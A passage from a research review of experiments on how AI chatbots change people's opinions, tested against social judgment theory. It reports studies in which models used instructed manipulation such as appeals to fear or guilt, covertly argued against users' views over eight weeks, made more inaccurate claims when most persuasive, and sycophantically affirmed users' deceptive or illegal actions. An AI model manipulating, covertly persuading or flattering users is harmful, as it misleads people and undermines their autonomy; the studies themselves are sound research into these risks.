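| Daughter vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Parents in the chatbot group were more likely to book or obtain a vaccination, although their willingness and confidence did not change significantly more than other parents' did. Their average score on questions about HPV rose from 6.3 to 7.1 out of 10. The effect on behaviour was mostly on appointments, as only 17 daughters in the chatbot group had received the vaccine within the two weeks, compared with one in the other group.

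Hou and colleagues suggest that beliefs and social norms may be too deeply ingrained for two weeks with a chatbot to change. That resembles the resistance social judgment theory predicts, but nearly three-quarters of parents were willing to vaccinate before the trial began. Practical obstacles probably held many of them back. They had to pay for the vaccine themselves, and the version most preferred was in short supply, with waits of six months or more. The chatbot could help with such problems because its database covered prices, clinics and how to book.

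The chatbot may mainly have helped willing parents to act. That would match the petition experiments, in which conversations changed behaviour mainly among people who already agreed. This is a guess, because Hou and colleagues compared the effect across regions and family backgrounds but not between willing and unwilling parents. They also did not measure involvement. Reminders may explain part of the effect too, since coordinators sent parents a link to the chatbot every four days.

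Sehgal and colleagues found the opposite. Their chatbots raised intentions to vaccinate but had no detectable effect on the number of vaccinations. The two trials do not necessarily conflict, because the estimates for vaccination are so imprecise. If 7% of children in the control group had been vaccinated after 45 days, the estimate for the usual-style chatbot would correspond to about 11%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 20%. An increase as large as the one in China would fit easily within that range.

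Practical help may matter more than persuasion once someone has to act. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Berdugo and Pan, 2025) summarises a randomised trial in Hong Kong in which a chatbot got more people vaccinated against pneumococcal disease than the standard intervention did. Sehgal and colleagues point out that this chatbot was part of a wider health service, unlike their own three-minute conversations. They also describe an experiment on bowel cancer screening in which a chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test at home, but not to have a colonoscopy, which is more invasive and harder to arrange. People could resist an argument for a colonoscopy because of the procedure itself, even if their attitude to screening isn't part of their identity.

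### Is health harder to influence than politics or finance?

The HPV trials are hard to compare with political experiments because the participants, models and questions all differ. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used the same basic design for public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

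In the policy experiments, participants considered a real national issue. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky. In the health experiments, they chose whether to learn about sleep, digestion or inflammation, and then compared two fictional supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects.

Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations with an AI to written cards. About a third of participants read cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for an option over at least five turns. In half of these conversations, it was instructed to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, it had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone.

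The conversations' advantage over the cards was largest in finance, smaller in policy and smallest in health. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the chatbot's preferred supplement, those who talked to a chatbot without instructions to manipulate were less likely to end up more strongly in favour of that supplement than those who read the cards. But the chatbot with those instructions persuaded more people to switch from one supplement to the other than the cards did.

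Involvement doesn't explain this ranking well. The conversations had their smallest and largest advantages with an invented supplement and an invented fund, and nobody could have had a long-standing attitude to either. Only the policy experiments used issues that people might already identify with, and policy came in the middle. Participants may have cared about sleeping better, but that stake in the outcome gave them no reason to defend one unfamiliar pill against another.

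The cards probably explain part of the ranking. They worked unusually well in health, where the researchers presented them as focus-group reviews, so it was harder for the chatbot to outperform them. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safety rules on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

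The HPV trials fit this account. Chatbots again had little or no advantage over written material, although both moved parents about as much as political arguments move people.

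## What makes a strongly held opinion give way?

In the HPV trials, leaflets and chatbots gave parents much the same information and changed their intentions by similar amounts. Perhaps people mainly respond to what they learn. Social judgment theory instead emphasizes how far a message is from a person's own view. Researchers can compare these explanations by having chatbots argue for the same position in different ways.

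In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each chatbot one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, and each of the others prescribed a strategy. In *moral reframing*, for example, the chatbot argues for a position in terms of the person's moral values. In *deep canvassing*, it asks about the person's experiences and listens without judging.

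The instruction to focus on facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, although both try to start from people's existing views.

### Information and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the chatbots' checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). In the most persuasive conditions, the chatbots made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. At 0.3 points each, the extra 17 claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points by which those conditions beat the average.

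This calculation is rough because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also change how organised or confident an argument sounds.

The most persuasive conditions were also less accurate. Fact-checking rated 30% of the claims in them as inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. People may therefore learn false information from a persuasive chatbot.

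Falsehoods don't seem to be why these chatbots were persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it persuaded people no better than when it had the usual instruction to use facts. But this was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive, which is better evidence.

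*Just the Facts* describes a more direct test of whether facts matter. In an experiment with 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows how many points belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original design | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
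| AI writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI uses no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. This experiment had no control group, but belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group of a second experiment, so the version without facts may have had very little effect.

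The shorter conversations contained about 18 claims instead of 26, yet worked at least as well. This is compatible with the *Science* experiments' estimate of 0.3 points per claim. At that rate, having fewer claims would weaken the effect by about 2.6 points, and this experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points.

Facts also weakened belief among people who cared about their theory. In the second experiment, conversations lowered it by 9.8 points among those who rated the theory very or extremely important to their worldview.

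These results are hard to explain with social judgment theory. Every version of the AI called the conspiracy theory false, so the distance between its position and the participant's was the same with and without facts, yet the effect differed. Social judgment theory could account for this by assuming that good arguments increase the fraction of the distance that people move. But under the threshold rule, that would also increase backfire, so a chatbot that uses many facts should push opponents further away. In the *Science* experiments, opponents instead moved furthest towards the chatbot's stance in the most persuasive conditions.

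Facts may be less persuasive when people disagree about values. Someone who opposes a flat tax because she thinks it would make poor families worse off might change her mind if she learned that they would pay no tax. Someone who opposes it because she thinks fairness requires the rich to pay a higher rate would have little reason to change hers. The *Science* figures are averages over hundreds of stances, so they can't show whether facts have the same advantage on issues people tie to their values.

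### Which belief should an argument target?

New information can change a belief without changing the opinion it supports. Suppose Lena supports the car ban mainly because she thinks it would clean the air, and a little because she thinks shops would gain customers. Two arguments each lower her confidence in one of these beliefs by 10 points. If each point of lost confidence lowers her support by half a point for the air but only a tenth of a point for the shops, the argument about the air lowers her support by 5 points and the one about the shops lowers it by 1.

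*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) reports two experiments based on this idea. Participants used a language model to describe a deeply held attitude and the belief they considered central to it (the *focal belief*). The researchers then randomly assigned them to read a factual argument against the focal belief, an argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned (a *distal belief*), or a placebo.

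Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they targeted, and those beliefs were still weaker a week later. But arguing against the focal belief produced a larger and more lasting change in people's attitudes. This may help explain why fact-checks often correct a belief without affecting political opinions, since fact-checkers choose claims for being false, whether or not anyone's opinion depends on them.

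The result also suggests that people's stated reasons are more than excuses. If people only made up reasons to defend a view they held on other grounds, they could keep the view after losing the argument about a reason. But someone who has just called a belief central and then starts to doubt it may feel obliged to report a weaker attitude in order to seem consistent. The lasting effect makes this explanation less likely, though people may remember their earlier answers.

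Surprisingly, Hackenburg and colleagues gained only about 0.4 points by giving chatbots information about participants, including their written reasons for their opinions. One possible explanation is that people reveal their reasons in conversation anyway, so a chatbot without this information can still respond to them. Another is that the participants were discussing randomly assigned stances. A reason someone thinks of on the spot for opposing a flat tax probably supports less of their opinion than a reason they have given for years.

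### Is a conversation better than a good message?

Campaigns often tailor messages to voters' age, religion or party. In two experiments in May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared this approach with a generic message and with conversation. The topics were immigration (1,862 Americans) and whether teachers should bring political views into the classroom (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view in one of four ways:

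- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's background;
- a conversation of six turns in which it argued directly;
- a motivational interview of six turns.

Most of the persuasive groups moved about 2.5 to 4 points more than the control groups, which read or chatted about board games. Neither tailoring nor direct conversation clearly improved on the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest approach and had no clear effect on opinions about immigration. Argyle and colleagues had told the chatbot not to introduce new arguments in these interviews, so the poor result fits the information explanation.

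The lack of a clear advantage for tailoring fits the corrected results of Salvi and colleagues, but the lack of any advantage for conversation is harder to reconcile with the *Science* experiments, in which conversations were clearly more persuasive than 200-word messages. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Argyle and colleagues tried to keep the arguments the same across the four groups to isolate the effect of interaction, and when another model summarised the main argument each participant received, the summaries were very similar. Their conversations also ended after six turns and took a few minutes at most. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed up to ten turns, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes, which gave the chatbots time to add new claims.

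The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. In the *Science* experiments, conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as a single message. For a message with a 3-point effect, that would mean an extra 1.5 points, which is about the smallest difference that Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect. But their estimates for conversation were no higher overall than those for a single message, so there is little sign that they missed an advantage of this size.

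*Just the Facts* reports that a single message tailored to the participant's own evidence had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range from 58% to slightly over 100%.

### Speaking to people's values

Facts can leave a person's values untouched, but a persuader might instead argue that those values support a different conclusion. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on transgender rights in November 2024. They first measured how much each of 2,877 Americans valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half then talked with GPT-4o for about six exchanges. The researchers had instructed it to argue for transgender rights by appealing to the moral values each person held most strongly. For example, it could tell someone who valued purity that many faiths teach the dignity of every person.

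After the conversation, people felt 4 to 5 points warmer towards transgender people than a control group that had no conversation. Their support for transgender rights rose by about 0.1 standard deviations. A week later, most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

Even the immediate effects are uncertain, because 12.2% of people assigned to the chatbot dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If those who left were the most hostile, the remaining participants would look more supportive than the original group. The effect on warmth could disappear under the worst assumptions about who dropped out.

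No group received a conversation that ignored their values, so the experiment can't show how much matching the arguments to those values contributed. Crabtree and colleagues instead had another model label the moral arguments in each conversation. People whose two main concerns were also the chatbot's two main themes ended up about 4.8 points warmer than people with no overlap, after adjustment for their values, ideology and initial feelings. But people who were already more receptive may have steered the conversation towards themes they liked.

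The labels also showed that GPT-4o often failed to follow its instructions. Fairness was the main theme in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the participant cared about most. The chatbot matched both of a participant's main concerns in only 36% of cases. Moral reframing may therefore have done poorly in the *Science* experiments because models told to speak to people's values fell back on fairness, which will not help with a listener who cares more about loyalty.

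Support for transgender rights rose less among people who put more weight on purity, loyalty or authority. Matching arguments to people's values was supposed to help most with this group, because many of them would otherwise hear arguments based on values they don't share. The smaller increase could mean that the position lay in their latitude of rejection, so better framing would not have helped, or that the chatbot rarely gave them the matched arguments it was supposed to give. A fair test would compare well-matched conversations with ones that deliberately appeal to other values.

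### Evidence and respect on people's most important issue

Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), researchers at the University of Copenhagen and King's College London, tested several styles of argument in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*. They asked 3,303 supporters of the main American and British parties to write down their position on the political issue most important to them, with their reasons. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument in the style of a social media reply. The reply used either evidence or emotion, was respectful or disrespectful (for example, sarcastic), and was open to compromise or not. It also mentioned the participant's party, the rival party or neither.

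The style of the counterargument strongly affected how people replied. When it was respectful, based on evidence, open to compromise and free of party labels, an estimated 47% of participants gave a reasoned and civil reply, compared with 24% when it had the opposite features. Evidence and respect also made people say they were more open to other views. But no feature detectably changed how strongly people held their position or how certain they were of it.

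Every group received a counterargument, so all of them may have moved by a similar amount. The experiment shows only that a better style did not move people further. In Velez and Liu's experiments, hostile messages made people more willing to make sacrifices for their position, but Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues did not ask about sacrifices.

The lack of an advantage for evidence matters more here because the *Science* experiments left the value of facts uncertain on these issues. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that people may hold unusually resistant opinions on issues they choose themselves, which would support social judgment theory. But a short reply has room for only a few facts. If the version with evidence contained three more checkable claims than the emotional one, we would expect a difference of about 0.9 points, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. Many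 participants may also have started at the end of the scale.

In the same experiment, participants also rated the writer of a disrespectful reply as more ideologically extreme, and the writer of a reply with evidence or an offer of compromise as less extreme. Tone can therefore make an opponent seem further away, as we would expect if insults increase contrast. According to social judgment theory, people should also have been harder to persuade when the opponent seemed more distant, but their positions did not differ. This isn't a complete test, because participants rated the writer and not the message, but it is evidence that perceived distance can change without affecting opinion.

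### Defending one's own view or the other side

People might be more willing to accept an argument if they think of it themselves. Classroom exercises that make students defend the opposing side rely on this idea, and participants in Salvi and colleagues' debates tended to move towards the side they were told to defend.

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) studied 527 Americans in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot about a topic such as postal voting or oil drilling. Some defended their own view and others had to argue against it, and the chatbot opposed whichever side the participant argued. The other 58 wrote an essay alone.

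People who defended their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the opposing side than people who argued against their own view. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* reports the same comparison and figure, so the two papers probably describe one experiment. Among people who defended their own view, those who faced a chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further than those who wrote an essay. The chatbot made no such difference to people who argued against their own view.

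This fits the information explanation, since people who defended their own view heard the chatbot's best arguments for the other side. People who argued against their own view had to come up with those arguments themselves, while the chatbot gave them new reasons to keep their original opinion. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of self-persuasion. In a fairer test, the chatbot would help people build the opposing case instead of attacking it.

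Zhu and colleagues found some signs that arguing the other side has different benefits. Participants who did this rated themselves as better at seeing other people's perspectives two weeks later, but not straight after the conversation. The increase was small (0.17 standard deviations), and the researchers had not planned this analysis. For these participants, a cooperative discussion also narrowed the gap between their feelings towards people on each side of the issue more than an adversarial debate did. The chatbot's manner made little difference to people who defended their own view.

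### Are latitudes still needed?

The information explanation is compatible with latitudes if facts can change what people find acceptable. Tomas might reject a partial car ban because he thinks the buses couldn't carry the extra passengers, then find it acceptable when he learns about a new tram line. His latitude of rejection would describe his views before the conversation but would not limit how far they could change. For latitudes to explain persuasion, they would have to predict whose views change when people hear the same new facts.

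Involved people may resist persuasion simply because they have already heard most of the arguments, in which case learning, not involvement, would explain their resistance. *Just the Facts* gives some evidence against this. People who had met more counterarguments to their conspiracy theory did not move detectably less. But the weaker people considered the counterarguments they had heard, the less they moved, by about 3.5 points per standard deviation. Resistance may therefore depend more on how people judged the arguments than on what they had heard. Judgment is also central to social judgment theory. However, some of those earlier counterarguments may really have been weak.

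There is only weak evidence that people resist persuasion more when their friends and family share their view, as Sherif's group expected. A conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points even among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared their conspiracy theory. The effect did not clearly shrink as more of a participant's friends and family agreed.

Focal beliefs are easier to reconcile with latitudes. People can reject every alternative to their preferred policy and still be open to evidence about whether that policy works. A persuader could avoid the latitude of rejection by arguing about the belief instead of the policy. Moral matching would work similarly, by connecting a position people reject to a value they hold. Crabtree and colleagues cite earlier research in which abortion-rights messages framed to fit people's values increased support for abortion rights,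 although their own experiment did not isolate the effect of matching.

Persuading people in small steps is the only one of these explanations that requires latitudes, and these experiments did not test it. Their chatbots had instructions to argue for a fixed position, not one that gradually moved away from the participant's. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of 266 people, chatbots debating a controversial topic drifted towards the participant's view, while the participants' own opinions barely changed. A chatbot that drifts this way may end up within someone's latitude of acceptance but have little left to persuade them of.

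## Do the changes last, and do they occur in everyday use?

Researchers measured most of the shifts described so far within minutes of a conversation, usually with a chatbot they had instructed to persuade. Opinions may later return to where they started, and people who use chatbots in everyday life rarely ask to hear the case against their own view.

### How long does a shift last?

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Those conversations had moved people by about 9 points, so 3 or 4 points were left.

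The study that compared AI with elite debaters had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policies again, and 2,782 answered. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance. AI's remaining effect is small, but it suggests that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for months.

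In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) followed people for up to 18 weeks. GPT-3.5 argued to Americans that people should be free to buy and sell kidneys. The conversations had three exchanges and took about four minutes. A control group instead wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Of the 632 participants, 350 were still answering after 18 weeks.

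The conversations immediately made people about 0.6 steps more favourable on a nine-point scale, or 7 points out of 100. After 18 weeks, those who had talked to the chatbot were still 0.32 steps more favourable than at the start, and Sheen concludes that the change was durable. But the comparison with the control group is less clear. The gap was about 4.5 points out of 100, and Sheen's test implies a confidence interval from roughly −2 to 11, so the effect may have vanished or may not have faded at all.

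Sheen also tested four styles of argument and found that only stories still had a statistically significant effect after seven weeks. This is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer, because all four styles produced similar shifts, between 0.14 and 0.22 standard deviations.

The table shows these results alongside those for the HPV chatbot that wrote in its usual style. Effects are in points out of 100.

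| Study | Issue | Straight afterwards | Follow-up | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | UK policies | About 9 | 1 month | 3 to 4 |
| Sehgal and colleagues | HPV vaccination | 12.1 | 45 days | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Sheen | Kidney markets | About 7 | 18 weeks | 4.5 (not significant) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | Ten UK policies | 12.9 | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 |
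| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | Ten UK policies | 7.3 | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 (not significant) |

### Do involved people drift back sooner?

Involvement could make a change of opinion last longer or fade sooner. Petty and Cacioppo's research suggests that people think harder about issues that matter to them, and that opinions they have thought through last longer. If so, an involved person whose opinion shifts should keep the new one. But Sherif's group believed that other people help to sustain involvement. Someone who softens during a conversation may soon return to the old view when they are back among friends who still hold it.

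No chatbot experiment seems to have compared how fast effects fade on core and peripheral issues. Sheen's second experiment comes closest. GPT-4o discussed either kidney markets or free trade with Americans, who Sheen expected to have thought more about free trade. Of the 867 participants, including a control group, 678 answered again a week later. Among those who talked to the chatbot, support initially rose by 0.27 standard deviations on each topic. A week later it was still 0.23 above its starting point for kidney markets and 0.25 for free trade.

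This gives no evidence that effects fade faster on the more familiar topic. But people can think about free trade without seeing their view of it as part of who they are. There was also little effect left to compare after a week, because the people who had talked to the chatbot no longer differed significantly from the control group.

Other experiments suggest that people don't immediately return to their old view on a subject that matters to them. Costello and colleagues followed believers in conspiracy theories for two months and found that the reduction in belief lasted. Arguments against people's focal beliefs also had a lasting effect on their attitudes. Neither result shows whether the change would have lasted longer if people had cared less.

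A week later, Sheen also asked people to write down an argument they had heard. Those who remembered one accurately had not changed their opinions more than those who did not (correlation −0.01). People may therefore keep a new opinion after forgetting the facts that led them to it. They would then have little to say when a friend repeats the old arguments, which could be a particular problem on issues their friends care about.

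### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A chatbot that people use for ordinary tasks could also try to influence them without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 participants. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally;
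- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. These percentages are closer to the shares of people changing sides that Chen and colleagues reported, and 21 is within the range of those results. They are not points on a 0–100 opinion scale.

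The open conversation therefore worked about as well as those in other single-session experiments. Unusually stubborn participants can't explain the weak covert effect, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. Single-session experiments seem to measure the effect of a persuasive conversation accurately, but they don't measure how often people would have one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that such experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

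The small average could mean that hidden arguments are weak or that few people heard them. Suppose only one in ten participants mentioned the policy, and the chatbot moved each of them by 0.34 standard deviations. The average over everyone would be 0.034, even though the hidden arguments worked almost as well as the open ones on the people who heard them. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than that of a hidden argument from the first week.

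Involvement could affect how often people hear an argument and how much it persuades them. Velez and Liu's participants were more likely to have recently discussed their core issue than their peripheral one, and people would probably also talk to a chatbot more often about issues they care about. That would give a covert persuader more chances, even if each argument had less effect. We therefore can't use a result for one economic policy chosen by researchers to estimate how much covert argument would move people on their core issues.

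### Influence without instructions to persuade

Most everyday chatbots are not instructed to argue for a political position. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that conversations that only gave information had no detectable effect on people's opinions. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A model told to argue for a side was clearly persuasive.

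But chatbots without persuasive instructions are not always neutral. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that voice conversations moved people in opposite directions depending on the chatbot's stance. Compared with a control group, opinions shifted by about 1.0 point in one direction and 0.4 in the other, on a scale from −5 to 5. The shifts did not seem to result from chatbots agreeing with what people already thought.

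AI's advantage over human experts also depends on conditions that may be missing outside an experiment. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the elite debaters it faced averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI was no more persuasive than coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

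The AI-written campaign texts that CBS News described may face a similar limit, since few voters want to read 300 words in a text message. An AI-written text might be about as persuasive as one from a skilled volunteer, but a campaign could send far more of the AI-written ones.

Some writers doubt that AI persuasion has had much effect outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of it, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects that persuasive ability will be hard to turn into real influence. These are good reasons not to assume that experimental effects carry over. But without a control group, a shift of one percentage point in an election would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that nothing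 happened.

### Can agreement change an opinion?

In everyday use, chatbots may agree with people more than they argue with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or something illegal.

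Social judgment theory's fourth prediction is that a message close to someone's anchor should barely change their opinion, and a message that agrees with them is about as close as possible. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested sycophantic chatbots in three experiments with 3,285 people, covering gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views.

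The prediction is about people's position, so the rise in certainty does not contradict it. Maria can become surer that the city should ban cars without wanting a stricter ban. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how this can happen even when nobody's identity is at stake. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule for number sequences with help from a chatbot. An ordinary GPT model tended to offer examples that fitted the participant's guess, and over three rounds participants' confidence in their guess rose by an average of 5.4 points. Examples that the chatbot chose because they fit a guess can't show that the guess is wrong, even though they seem like more evidence for it.

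The rise in extremity is a more serious problem for the theory, but that depends on what the chatbot argued for. If Ivo supports the car ban at 80 and an agreeable chatbot argues for 90, the message is within his latitude of acceptance, and under the threshold rule he moves 2 points, to 82. If his latitudes then re-centre on his new position and the chatbot argues for a position 10 points beyond it, he moves to 84. After five such conversations he would be at 90, so steps small enough to fit the prediction can add up to a large change.

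Under these assumptions, agreeable chatbots could make highly involved people more extreme even if opposing ones couldn't make them more moderate. Ivo would reject an argument for 30 but accept every step towards 100. This is the small-steps strategy in reverse, and it could happen without any plan to persuade if a chatbot agreed a little too strongly each time. To test this, researchers would need to measure the positions the chatbot's messages took and follow people over several conversations.

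In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, GPT-4 argued for or against the political views of 1,968 people on subjects such as housing and immigration. People became less confident in their views when it argued against them, and some of the reduction lasted for up to 21 days. Their confidence did not rise when it argued for their views, although some other experiments have found that agreement strengthens people's views.

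This fits the fourth prediction better than the results of Rathje and colleagues do. The disagreement could come from the models, the topics or the way the chatbots agreed. A ceiling effect might also explain why confidence didn't rise, if many people were already close to certain. In the experiments on voters, however, people who talked to a chatbot on their own candidate's side came to support that candidate more strongly, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that agreement is always harmless, nor does it show a large change in anyone's position.

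Agreement from a chatbot can also affect how people see their own behaviour, a subject very close to their self-image. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Even one sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. They also became more convinced they had been in the right, according to the 2025 preprint of the same research. People may begin such a conversation unsure whether they behaved well, so the chatbot could be settling a doubt rather than strengthening a firm view.

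### Does a donation show involvement?

Sherif's group considered people's actions a better sign of involvement than their ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues measured action in an experiment with 2,888 people. Each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional fundraiser, or to a chatbot that discussed an unrelated subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children.

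The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was therefore more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the fundraisers' effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The fundraisers had experience, and their firm had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, but they may have been more used to speaking than typing.

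People can care deeply about children in need, but probably few would object to helping them, so a request to donate would rarely fall in someone's latitude of rejection. Participants didn't have to abandon a view they had defended for years, and the researchers provided the money. Hackenburg and colleagues measured participants' support for the charity and willingness to donate beforehand, but someone can support a charity without seeing it as part of who they are.

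The result is closer to the petition experiments, in which conversations changed behaviour mainly among people who already agreed. The AI raised more than the fundraisers partly by persuading more people to give and partly through larger gifts from those who gave, neither of which requires a change of opinion about the charity.

In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour most. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if the two effects don't match, we can't learn from research on opinions alone which methods will make people act. Conversations full of information were also less effective at producing political action, so for the donation experiment the researchers told the AI to give facts about what a donation would achieve.

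About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations. We would expect participants to have kept giving more if the conversations had made the charity part of how they saw themselves.

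## Do existing experiments measure involvement well enough to test the theory?

No published experiment on AI persuasion appears to have measured participants' latitudes, which would mean asking them to sort statements before a chatbot argued with them. Researchers such as Mou and colleagues have given latitudes only to simulated people. We therefore know how far people moved, but not whether the chatbot was arguing for something they had rejected or something they had left open. Researchers testing the theory have to use stand-ins for involvement, each of which can mislead.

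### Stand-ins for involvement

The most direct stand-in for involvement is a rating of how important the issue is. But two residents could both rate the car ban at 90 out of 100 for different reasons. One runs a delivery firm and would lose money. The other has campaigned for cyclists for twenty years and sees that as part of who she is. They may respond differently to a strong argument. If a chatbot moves people like the first by 12 points, people like the second by 4 and everyone else by 8, and the first two groups are the same size, importance will seem to make no difference.

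Some researchers measure involvement but use it only as a control variable. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a study of flattering chatbots, did this after asking people how involved they were in the issue of self-driving cars. Controlling for involvement adjusts for involved people having different attitudes in general, but it doesn't test whether involvement changes the chatbot's effect.

Certainty is a poor measure of involvement because people can be certain of things they don't care about. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered factual questions and then discussed them with a human or an AI. More confident people moved less, though even answers given with 95% confidence moved by 29 points. Few people tie their identity to a quiz answer, so ego-involvement can't explain why confident people moved less. A researcher who used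 certainty to measure involvement would wrongly count this result as support for the theory.

Measuring involvement by how extreme a person's position is misses many involved people. Carolyn Sherif reported that most of the committed Republican supporters in one election study chose statement B, one step short of the most extreme statement, A. More than half of them did not endorse A, and nearly 20% rejected it. Counting only people who chose A as involved would have put most of the party's active supporters in the less involved group.

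Party identity is relevant only if a person connects the issue with the party. A loyal Conservative may have no opinion on how councils should license street markets. If a chatbot persuades him as much as anyone else on that subject, that doesn't show how he would respond to an argument against his party.

Salvi and colleagues graded whole topics, which leaves out differences between people. For example, the parent of a disabled child might count as a low-strength case in a debate on disability benefits.

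Misclassifying people in this way can hide a large effect. Suppose a chatbot moves truly involved people by 6 points less than others. If 60% of the "high involvement" group and 40% of the "low involvement" group are truly involved, the gap between the two groups will be only 1.2 points.

### How researchers choose issues

Researchers comparing persuaders have good reason to avoid issues on which most people have made up their minds. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, chose less polarised topics for an early experiment led by Esin Durmus, as people were less likely to have fixed views on them. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, participants rated their stance on a social issue from 1 to 7, read a short argument and rated their stance again. The choice of topics made differences between models easier to detect, but it left out the issues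 on which the theory predicts the most resistance.

For the first conversation in the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten stances from opinion polls. They wanted a range of policy areas, a balance of liberal and conservative positions, and moderate public support, so that opinions had room to move in both directions. Requiring moderate support excludes one-sided issues, but some of the remaining ones may be very involving. If half the public rates a policy at 10 and the other half at 90, the average is 50, the same as when everyone is indifferent.

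The later conversations covered 697 other stances, but the researchers assigned them at random, so few participants would have received their own core issue.

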